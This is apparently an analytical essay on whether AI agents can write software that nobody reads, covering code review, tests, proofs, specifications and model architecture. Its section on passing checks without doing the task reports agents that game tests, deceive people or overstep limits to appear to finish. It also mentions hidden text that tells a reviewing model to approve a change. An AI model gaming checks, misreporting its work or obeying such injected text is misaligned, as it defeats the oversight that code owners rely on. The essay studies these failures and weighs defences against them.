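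AI also seems to help developers less with old code. At the company in the output study, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The older projects also used older technology, so age may not be the cause. But if AI-written systems become as hard to change as old human-written ones, today's gains will partly fade as those systems age.

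The earlier research that He and colleagues summarise has mixed results. Open-source projects that adopted Cursor worked faster at first but ended up with more complex code, and in other studies agents' code needed rewriting more often. But in a controlled experiment, developers found code that others had written with AI no harder to extend than code written without it. People had worked alongside the AI in that experiment, so the result may not apply to code that nobody read.

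A few months of success would look much the same whether or not a system was decaying. Suppose each month's changes leave the code slightly more tangled, so that the next month's changes take 3% more work. After five months, a change takes 16% more work, which a team could easily miss while its models were improving. After five years, it takes almost six times as much. A company could test for this by having agents build a similar feature every few months with the same model and recording how much work each one took.

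## What can take the place of a person reading every line?

Code that nobody reads still needs checking, and the sceptic's fourth premise was that no other check is as good as a human reader. To test that premise, we first need to know how many faults readers find.

### What reviewers find

Earlier research cited in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found that inspections, in which people read code or designs systematically, find 57% of the defects on average, with a range of 20% to 93%. In the study's own experiment, reviewers found about 43% of the defects when they read in their own way and 35% when they followed a checklist. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts one of the better results, in which inspection found 82% of the known defects in an IBM product. That percentage probably overstates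 the share of defects found, because it leaves out those that nobody ever discovered.

Careful reading is also slow. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006 and comes from the company that supplied the review software. It recommends reading no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes at a time. Above 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. The programming blog Entropic Thoughts gives a similar limit of about 300 lines an hour. At that speed, a fresh reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes.

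At 300 lines an hour, a system of 100,000 lines takes about 333 hours to read. One person reading for 90 minutes a day would need 222 working days. At $120 an hour, the rate used earlier for a human engineer, the reading would cost $40,000, twice what Anthropic spent to have agents write a compiler of that size. If the code contained 1,000 faults and the reader found 57% of them, 430 would remain.

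Most defects that code reviewers find would not make a program give wrong results. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified more than 700 defects from industrial and student reviews. Three-quarters did not affect what the software visibly did, but fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. Such defects matter a great deal in software that has to last for years, and a substitute for human review that only catches wrong results would miss them.

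AI-written code puts more strain on reviewers. At the company that doubled its output, the number of changes tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merging, after allowing for their size and author.

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that companies should stop requiring people to review agents' code. Monperrus thinks reviewers too easily approve AI code that reads well, as the New Relic survey also suggested, so review gives only an appearance of safety. The paper offers no new experiments, and much of its evidence on human review predates coding agents. But the detection rates above support the more modest conclusion that a substitute does not have to be perfect to match human readers, who often miss about half of the defects.

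### Why people trust code they have not read

Every company depends on compilers, operating systems and libraries that its staff have never read. This trust is reasonable because many other people run the same version, so someone has probably found and reported any serious fault, and the maintainers have fixed it. People also rely on colleagues' code without reading all of it. They know the colleague's record and can ask what a strange line is for, and the colleague will have to help when the code breaks.

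A program that agents finished this morning has no record of this kind. Once thousands of people have used a version of it for a year, that version deserves much the same trust as a library, whoever wrote it. But agents may rewrite half of the program during that year, and the new half will have no record. The owner therefore needs checks that work before anyone has used the code.

### Tests, types and reference programs

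A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right one. Once someone has written it, a computer can repeat it after every change for almost nothing. But it covers only the inputs someone thought of. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified and used them to recheck work by Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of its repairs that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some other input.

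A computer can also generate inputs at random. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for each one, only a property that every right answer has. For a program that compresses files, the property might be that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Random tests are good at finding inputs no person would think of, but they can easily miss rare faults. If a fault appears on one input in a million, 100,000 random inputs have less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Testing tools improve the odds by favouring unusual inputs.

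A type system labels each value with its kind, and the compiler rejects any program that mixes kinds wrongly. In the online shop described earlier, dollars and euros could be different types, and a line that added them would not compile. The check rules out this mistake for every possible input without running the program. It would not catch a 20% discount that should have been 10%, because both are percentages.

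If a trusted program already does the same job, a harness can run both and compare the results, as Anthropic's did with the C compiler. The comparison can reveal errors only in the cases it includes. *Let's talk about LLMs* describes how Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular website framework with a large set of tests. The team worked out which features the new version had and copied the tests for those. One test the team missed checks that a security feature fails safely when part of it is absent. The first public release could not run even the default Next.js application and had security faults, although AI agents had reviewed the changes.

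### Review by another model

A second model can read every change, along with the surrounding code, the tests and the history of each function. It costs far less than a person and doesn't get tired. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and that a person step in only if the agent is unsure or the change is risky.

The benefit depends on whether the reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose each model misses 20% of faults. In the middle column of this table, their misses are unrelated. In the last column, half of each model's misses are faults that all the models miss.

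| Models reviewing | Faults missed, unrelated misses | Faults missed, half shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

When reviewers share blind spots, adding a third, or even a hundredth, achieves almost nothing. The model that wrote the code may have the same blind spots. Monperrus acknowledges this problem and suggests using several agents built on different models.

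*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. An AI and a human overlapped 5.1% of the time, so replacing one human on a panel with an AI barely reduced the variety of criticism. The overlap between AI reviewers suggests that a second one adds less than the first, though code may be different, and reviewers who notice the same things don't necessarily miss the same things.

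Model review also has a weakness that human review lacks. An attacker can hide text in a proposed change that tells the reviewing model to approve it, and Monperrus writes that no complete defence exists.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification covers every possible input. Someone writes the specification as a statement in logic, and a person or an agent writes a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker such as Lean then checks each step against fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks.

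Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by reading the numbers in order and remembering the largest so far. Nobody can test it on every possible list, but a proof can show that it always works. The proof uses an invariant, which is a statement that stays true throughout. Here, the invariant is that the remembered number is one of those read so far and none of the others is larger. This is true after the first number. If it is true before the program reads another number, it is also true afterwards, because the program keeps the larger of the two. So it is still true when the program has read the whole list, however long the list is.

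In systems such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the author guides the proof and a small core program checks it. In others, such as Dafny and Verus, the author adds invariants to the code and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. This is faster but leaves the author with fewer options when the solver fails.

Until recently, people had to write these proofs by hand. The C compiler CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Researchers verified the core of the operating system seL4 in 2009. It has only about 8,700 lines of C, but the proof took around 20 person-years, including work on new methods and tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to this labour more than to any limit of the theory.

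AI is well suited to this work because software can check proofs almost perfectly. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-Prover used Lean's checker to score the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. By 2026 specialised models were no longer necessary. *Harnessing Code Agents* reports that Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, did better than systems designed for the purpose when it was given whole lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a proof.

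Agents have since produced verified software at a scale that once took years. In *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, the developers of the proof language F* report that agents wrote a garbage collector, the part of a language's software that frees unused memory, for the language OCaml. It has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof, and it can replace the collector in one version of OCaml. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote and verified a collection of security software. In *Lean Squad* (2026), Syme had agents choose what to verify in three existing projects, write the specifications and prove them. The agents proved more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

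Large companies already use verified code. Amazon has put a verified program for protecting personal data into one of its cloud services, and Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, while engineers keep changing it. A Microsoft engineer on that project says the team is verifying code faster than it can write it (Lean, 2026).

Agents still struggle when a proof has to span many parts of a system. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects adapted from real software, with 2,705 specifications. The agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent fully solved 27 projects, and ten were not solved by any agent, even when the researchers supplied the code. The agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of first proving shared lemmas, and on harder projects a change to the code in one file could break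 proofs in another. The claim about review concerns large systems, so these failures matter more to it than the successes on single functions.

A proof also rules out only the errors it covers, in the code it covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports on testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with random inputs. In 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors. The testing found two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. *PAgE 2026 Keynote* (2026) notes that users of the verifier Verus still have to trust the verifier itself, its solver, the compiler and the specification. Millions of people can share and test the first three, but each new program needs its own specification.

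### The specification problem

Suppose a company asks an agent for a function that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in order. The proof checker would correctly accept a function that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no items out of order.

The specification must therefore also require the output to contain the same items. Even that is ambiguous. If it means only that every item in one list appears somewhere in the other, the function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. A full specification for sorting numbers has two conditions:

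- for any two positions i and j in the output, if i comes before j, the item at i is no larger than the item at j;
- every item appears exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

These conditions leave only one correct output for any list of numbers. They aren't enough for a list of customers sorted by surname, because they don't determine which of two Smiths comes first. The company may not care about that order, or another program may depend on it.

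Real specifications go wrong in the same way. Ma and colleagues describe a charting library that cut off part of some graphs. Their specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second condition, a frame far too large for the graph would pass.

When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications for such repairs, only 56% passed the researchers' audit. The rest usually covered only part of the required behaviour, as in the sorting example. Writing and proving its own specifications did not help the model repair more faults, but when the researchers supplied a correct specification, its success rate rose from 85% to 95%. *VeriBench* (2026) likewise finds that stating the theorem is at least as much of a bottleneck as proving it. People make these mistakes too, and Ye and colleagues found errors in specifications that experts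 had already reviewed by hand.

Better proof tools cannot remove this problem, because no proof can show that a formal statement matches what someone meant in ordinary language. Sometimes an existing program can supply the specification. For Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, software generated a correctness condition from each piece of the original code, and AI then produced verified translations of 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook. For new software, a person can read the specification instead of the code. This saves a lot of work for a sorting function, whose specification is two lines long however complicated the code is, but much less for an insurance policy with hundreds of exceptions, where a full specification may be nearly as long as the program.

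### Brooks's limit

Fred Brooks described this difficulty in "No Silver Bullet". He separated the essential difficulty of deciding exactly what software must do from the accidental difficulty that comes from the tools. Writing out the code is mostly accidental. If a tool removes a share s of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − s) times as fast, so a tenfold gain requires removing nine-tenths of the work. *Let's talk about LLMs* adds a rule of thumb from Brooks's earlier writing, that coding takes only one-sixth of the time on a software task. Writing all the code instantly would then make the job only 1.2 times as fast.

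Brooks's arithmetic is right, but it limits only tools that just write code. Agents also run tests and find and repair faults, which Brooks counted separately from coding. OpenAI's team estimated that its million-line product took a tenth of the usual time. If that is accurate, either nine-tenths of the work was accidental or the agents also took over some of the essential part. People still decided what the product should do, so Brooks's argument is a better guide to which work will remain than to how much faster the whole job can get.

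### Passing the check without doing the task

The function that returns an empty list could be an accident, but training can also push a model towards such solutions. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter this problem, known as reward hacking, as they rely more on reinforcement learning. Whatever check replaces a human reader, an agent might learn to pass it without doing the work.

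METR found that agents often cheat on long tasks. When it reviewed runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

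Cheating rates differ greatly between models. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from 25 scenarios, published by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A company therefore cannot expect any of these rates to hold in its own work.

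Even a rate as low as 0.8% would amount to 16 of the 2,000 changes used to build the system in the earlier example. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents encounter such opportunities many times a day (TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

These faults are harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. Ordinary mistakes can occur anywhere, so a good set of tests will catch most of them. But a model that has learned to satisfy the tests makes faults that the tests do not cover, so a check that stops 90% of ordinary mistakes may stop far fewer of these. It helps to hide some checks from the agent, and to have a different model or a person examine how the agent got its result. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that plain instructions to the model sometimes help too.

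### Gradual release

Some faults appear only in real use. Many companies therefore release a change to a small share of users first, monitor it automatically, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. This limits the damage but takes longer to reveal rare faults. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a new fault affects one in 10,000. If everyone gets the change at once, about 100 requests fail on the first day. If 1% of users get it, about one request fails on average, and the chance of seeing the fault at all that day is roughly 63%.

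The method works only if the company can detect the harm and undo it. Monitoring software detects a crash, but it may not detect an interest payment that is a few cents too low. Restoring the old version doesn't bring back stolen records.

Frequent repairs also have a downside. *Let's talk about LLMs* cites a report by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which found that AI adoption came with faster delivery but also more releases that needed urgent fixes. DORA looked for signs that the extra speed made up for the instability and found none. CircleCI, a company that runs automated checks on code, reported in 2026 that only 70.8% of attempts to merge changes into main codebases succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years, and that teams took 13% longer to recover from failures. In some of the failed attempts, the checks worked as intended and stopped bad changes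 before users saw them.

A company can use different methods for different parts of its code. If a fault in a page layout can be undone in a minute, tests and gradual release may be enough. Code that moves money or controls access needs proof, a careful human reader, or both. If that code makes up 5% of a system of 100,000 lines, reading it takes about 17 hours, instead of 333 for the whole system. The company must also make sure that the other 95% cannot bypass it, and types and proofs can help with that.

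## Would autonomous software engineering need a different architecture?

The sceptic's fifth premise was that the models' weaknesses come from the architecture, so neither more scale nor better tools will remove them. If that is right, tests, proofs and reviewing models can reduce the need for people to read the code but cannot end it until something replaces the transformer. But people use "a new architecture" for changes of very different sizes, some of which have already happened.

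### What counts as a paradigm shift

Engineers can improve the harness without changing the model, for example by adding a better search tool. Developers can change how the model learns, including what its training rewards and whether its weights keep changing during use. They can also change the network's design, as they did when the transformer replaced older networks. A paradigm shift is a change in the network's design or in how it learns. More computing power, more data and better harnesses do not count as paradigm shifts.

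Reasoning models are a borderline case of a paradigm shift. They use the same kind of network as earlier models, and their weights still stay fixed after training. But with reinforcement learning, they learn from their own successful attempts as well as from predicting human text. If that counts as a paradigm shift, it had happened by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Ruthenis and Lunt made their forecasts in 2025, so they must have meant a further change, and Lunt's argument requires a change to the network itself.

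Since 2019, changes to model design seem to have mattered less than changes to training data. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers paired model designs with text collections from different years, trained small models on each pairing, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Models trained on the 2025 text matched those trained on the 2019 text with a twelfth of the computing power. The newer design, which included better training settings, matched the older one with a bit more than a quarter of the computing power. All the designs were transformers, so the experiment cannot show how much replacing the transformer would help.

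The researchers also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale. A new architecture could therefore be important even if it looks unimpressive in a small test.

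### Tools or training?

Marcus thinks the recent gains from code interpreters, verification and harnesses vindicate neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or programs. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, credited 18 months of OpenAI's gains to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

These explanations overlap because reinforcement learning for programming depends on a symbolic tool, the software that runs the tests. The model needs this tool for training, but afterwards it programs better even without the tool.

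Experiments that change only the model or only the harness show that both matter. In METR's pilot, people worked faster on the same task with a newer model. In another experiment, a better harness let a model solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without any change to its weights.

Marcus's explanation poses a problem for the fifth premise. If better tools around a transformer produced most of the gains in programming, even better tools might produce the rest.

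### Learning that continues during use

Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current models lack this ability. Their weights do not change after training, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless the harness saves it.

An engineer who has worked on a codebase for two years knows which part tends to break when another changes. This familiarity is probably one reason METR's maintainers repaired their software so much faster than outside contractors did. An agent that starts every task with no memory of earlier ones is always as unfamiliar with the code as an outside contractor.

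The existing substitutes are long context and written notes. A model's context is the text it can process at once. At ten tokens a line, a context of a million tokens would hold about 100,000 lines of code. The company that doubled its output had 6.5 million lines, enough to fill 65 such contexts, so an agent there has to search for the relevant files and rely on notes about the rest.

Notes have been good enough for some large projects. Carlini's agents relied on notes from earlier sessions and built a working compiler, though they kept breaking existing features. OpenAI's engineers needed automatic rules to stop Codex from copying bad patterns. Neither project tested agents with continual learning for comparison, so we can't tell how many of these problems it would have prevented.

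Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much agents learn from their own work. Parth Asawa, who helped develop *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), complains in a talk that people discuss how smart agents are and ignore how much they learn (Asawa). *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 tasks. After each task, the agent receives feedback and can save or revise a skill, a piece of know-how it can reuse in later tasks. To measure how much the saved skills helped, the researchers compare the agent's results with those of an agent that does every task independently. SWE-Bench-CL, a test described in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), arranges repairs to the same codebase in a sequence.

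*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 11 leading model variants in four harnesses, which kept reusable material from one task to the next while the models' weights stayed fixed. It concluded that continual learning is a key challenge for current harnesses. This supports the sceptic's view that notes are an imperfect substitute, but it does not show whether better harnesses could close the gap.

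### Can notes ever be enough?

Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that they cannot. He distinguishes information, such as the fact that a function has moved, from knowledge, which includes new ways of understanding a subject. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert's brain has changed over those 20 years.

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training text, then put several textbooks on the subject in its context. Almost every sentence in the textbooks connects one unfamiliar concept to another, and a reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors. A person could learn the concepts gradually over some weeks. The model's weights never change, so for every new token it has to make sense of the textbooks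 again within its fixed number of layers. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to build on the subject, but nobody has run the experiment.

A commenter replies that the model could write itself a simple explanation of a matrix and build on it in later passes to reach harder ideas. Reinforcement learning could train it, perhaps very inefficiently, to write explanations that work well for it. Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain such explanations. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem supports the commenter's view in principle, because a transformer can carry out very long calculations by writing out the steps. Byrnes accepts that a model could mechanically imitate a computer this way but denies that it would understand the new concepts.

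Whether autonomous software engineering needs a different architecture depends on how many new concepts a codebase contains. An insurer's system has its own names and rules, but models already know about databases, queues and functions from training. Byrnes thinks models are more likely to fail on unusual private codebases with many interrelated parts. He also thinks someone who had read billions of lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. Notes may therefore be enough for ordinary business software, even if Byrnes is right about new fields of science.

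### Changing the weights

The alternative is to update the model's weights as it works. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* proposed a separate "sleep" phase in which a model takes in new facts while limiting this damage. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points to work from February by the company Sakana, in which one network reads a document and produces a small weight update for another without the usual slow training.

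Researchers at Georgia Tech tested ways to update language models with new information, using 41 invented scenarios set between 2030 and 2035 so the models could not already know the answers. Their method, Synapse, uses another language model to turn the events into training articles and questions. Inc. Russia reports that it raised Llama 3.1's accuracy to 74%, compared with 63% for one of the best alternatives. The advantage was especially clear on questions that required connecting several events, but a database search was better for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed. A coding agent might similarly benefit from learning how a system's parts fit together while still looking up exact function names.

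A model can edit its own weights directly. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and other universities gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and some marked mathematics problems, but no training tools. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). In the main set of eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Continual learning would require gains to build on each other, but these did not because every session began from the original weights. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves.

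None of these experiments had a model work on one codebase for months and become better at maintaining it. Even a method that did this would have drawbacks. A reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that every company would need its own copy of the model, and that the learning would have to start again when the company moved to a newer model. The company could keep using written notes after such a move. A model that changes every day is also harder to check, because last month's error rate may no longer apply. The Illinois researchers want a person to approve each new version that a model makes of itself.

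### Thinking without words

In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer must become a token before it can return to the bottom layer. Recurrent designs remove this requirement. One such design, latent reasoning, uses the model's last hidden state as its next input, so the model can compute for several steps without producing tokens. Another runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token.

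Shibo Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, built Coconut, a system that tested latent reasoning on the small model GPT-2. It solved 97% of a set of logic problems that required planning, compared with about 78% for a written chain of thought. It did worse on school mathematics, solving 34% of problems compared with 43%. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that could repeat its middle layers. Its scores on some reasoning tests rose as it repeated them more, until it used as much computation per token as a model with 50 billion weights.

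In programming, such a model might be able to consider how a change affects many parts of a system without putting each partial result into words. It would still forget the codebase after each task. Commenters on Byrnes's essay disagreed about whether this kind of feedback would let a model with fixed weights learn new concepts.

Recurrence also has two drawbacks. First, it slows training, because each step of latent reasoning depends on the one before, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Second, nobody can read the hidden reasoning. When no person reads the code, a written chain of thought is one of the few ways to discover that an agent planned to cheat on a test.

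### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an agent's actions. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, wants to build AI on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change, rather than predicting every pixel or word, which lets it ignore irrelevant detail. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. For now, planning with such models works only on fairly short and specific tasks.

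Supporters hope a better model of cause and effect would make long plans more reliable. In software, it might help an agent foresee how a design will hold up when the business changes, one of the weaknesses Cognition reports. It would be less useful for predicting what a program will do in the next second, because the agent can run the program and find out.

A world model does not necessarily require a new network architecture either. V-JEPA 2 uses transformers and differs from language models mainly in how it learns. In September 2025 Meta released Code World Model, a transformer with 32 billion weights trained partly on records of how variables change as programs run. With extra inference-time compute, it solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified.

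### Symbolic systems and learning without human text

Marcus uses "neurosymbolic AI" broadly enough to include a language model with a code interpreter. By that definition, today's coding agents are neurosymbolic systems, and the change of architecture has already happened. In a narrower sense, a neurosymbolic system would represent rules and objects explicitly inside its own reasoning.

The strongest recent results, including the garbage collector that agents wrote and verified, come from the broad kind. In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and ordinary software scores the results. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. In programming, a proof checker can rule out wrong results on untested inputs if the specification is right.

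Other researchers want AI to learn by trial and error without human text. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. An AI programmer trained this way would not copy bad habits from human code or run short of human examples.

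However, a game has fixed rules for who wins, while most software has no fixed rule for judging whether it succeeds. An agent that had never learned from people could discover a faster sorting method, but it would not know what an insurance customer expects. Researchers still train models on human text and have replaced only some of the tasks that people write. In a 2025 system called Absolute Zero, a model invented its own programming problems and a computer checked the answers, but the model had already had ordinary pretraining.

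Learning from experience can also take a lot of it. Transformer contrasts the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida requires of a learner with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered, plus billions in simulation. A coding agent can practise on small programs with little time and compute, but it cannot work through millions of ten-year software projects.

### Is a new architecture necessary?

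A new architecture could be useful without being necessary. To show that autonomous software engineering needs one, a sceptic has to identify a failure that meets three conditions. The failure must persist from one generation to the next, since otherwise further development of the same kind may remove it. It must come from the current architecture, since otherwise a new architecture might have it too. And it must be a failure that no harness, checker or other program outside the model can repair.

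| Failure | Persists across generations? | Comes from the architecture? | Impossible to repair from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few layers for a long calculation in one pass | Yes | Yes | No, the model can write out steps or run a program |
| Mistakes that build up over many steps | Yes, but much less in reasoning models | Doubtful, since training reduced them | No, checks and retries help |
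| Reward hacking | Yes, at very different rates | Probably not | Unknown, since hidden checks catch only some of it |
| Insecure code | Yes, but less often | No clear evidence | No, though current tools miss some faults |
| Poor judgement about long-term design | Yes, but improving | Unknown | No, a person can choose the design without reading every line |
| No lasting memory of a codebase | Yes | Partly | Unknown, since notes help but may not be enough |

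No failure in the table clearly meets all three conditions. The limit on layers is the closest to a mathematically proven weakness of the architecture, but models can overcome it by using a chain of thought. Reward hacking is serious, but Gray Swan found very different cheating rates among models that probably all use transformers. A shared architecture cannot explain the difference, though it could still prevent developers from eliminating cheating entirely.

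The lack of lasting memory is the best candidate for a limitation that would require a new architecture. It has persisted in every generation so far, and it could matter more as systems age. But developers can update a transformer's weights. They keep the weights fixed partly because one tested model is much easier to offer to millions of users. Continual learning would be a paradigm shift because it would change how models learn, but it might not require a new architecture.

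It is also unclear whether a software company needs it. Engineers can maintain a codebase after everyone who wrote it has left, because they can learn the system from documents, tests and the code itself. But those engineers keep learning over the following months, while an agent with fixed weights depends on its notes.

A company could help settle this by having one group of agents maintain a system for a year with notes, and another maintain an identical copy with both notes and regular updates to its weights. If the first group stopped improving while the second made steadily fewer mistakes, the case for continual learning would be strong. To establish that agents without continual learning need people to review their code, the experiment would also have to show that the first group remained too unreliable to work without review, however good its notes and checks became. Current evidence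 can't rule out that result, because few AI-written systems are old enough.

### What the best-known sceptics claim

Many prominent sceptics are discussing human-level AI, a higher standard than building software. LeCun said before leaving Meta that scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and believes the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Both could be right even if transformers with good harnesses learned to maintain large systems.

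Stanford's AI100 project, which assesses the state of AI every five years, published its latest report in November 2026. Its 12-member panel, which included Sara Hooker, concluded that new, high-quality data for scaling is running short and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason (Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). None of these requires abandoning the transformer. The panel also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues (Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

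Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said "I bet there is another new architecture to find". He expects it to bring as large a gain as the transformer brought over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before it. His bet that something better exists doesn't imply that current designs cannot build large software. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, reads more into the remark and treats it as an admission that scaling has failed.

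More optimistic researchers also name learning as a weak point. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three of them for the most likely technical reason AI might not transform the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that models might excel at whatever people put in a benchmark but not generalise beyond it, and that continual learning might remain unsolved. Millidge thought this outcome unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, pointed to models' weaker judgement and limited ability to check themselves. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten wondered how far a transformer with reinforcement learning is from the best learner a chip could run.

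In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that models lack basic learning abilities and says this limits their usefulness at work. But he argues that better learning methods tend to spread beyond their first use. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for images and much else. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. If a future learning method spreads as easily, it could improve software engineering even if researchers first developed it for something else.

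### How soon could a paradigm shift come?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if the sceptic is right and software does need a paradigm shift, this would not justify expecting a long delay. He estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for an advance of the same size is another nine years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance as large as that is 16 years.

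He then calculates the chance of a much shorter wait. If today is a random point in the gap between two breakthroughs, there is a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter of the gap, in which case the remaining wait is at most a third of the time already elapsed. More generally, if T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance that the next one comes within t years is t/(T + t).

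| Chance that the breakthrough has come | As large as the transformer (T = 9) | As large as deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks a new paradigm is needed should see a 25% chance of one arriving within three to five years. Under the same assumption, the last row of the table gives a 25% chance that another transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years. The calculation is a good argument against being certain of a long delay, but it gives no reason to expect a short one.

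The result also depends on which breakthrough you count from. Counting from chain of thought in 2024, which is on Alexander's own list of landmarks, gives a 25% chance within eight months. The same chance takes about 23 years if you count from the first neural networks in the 1950s. He reasonably chooses the transformer, because sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong there.

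Even a breakthrough of the right size might not give agents the ability they lack. If only half of such breakthroughs did, the chance of a useful one within three years would be about one in eight. Alexander expects companies to adopt a new paradigm quickly, because they already have the computing power that the transformer's early developers had to wait for. But it may need different chips and software, and companies would still have to find out whether the systems it builds last.

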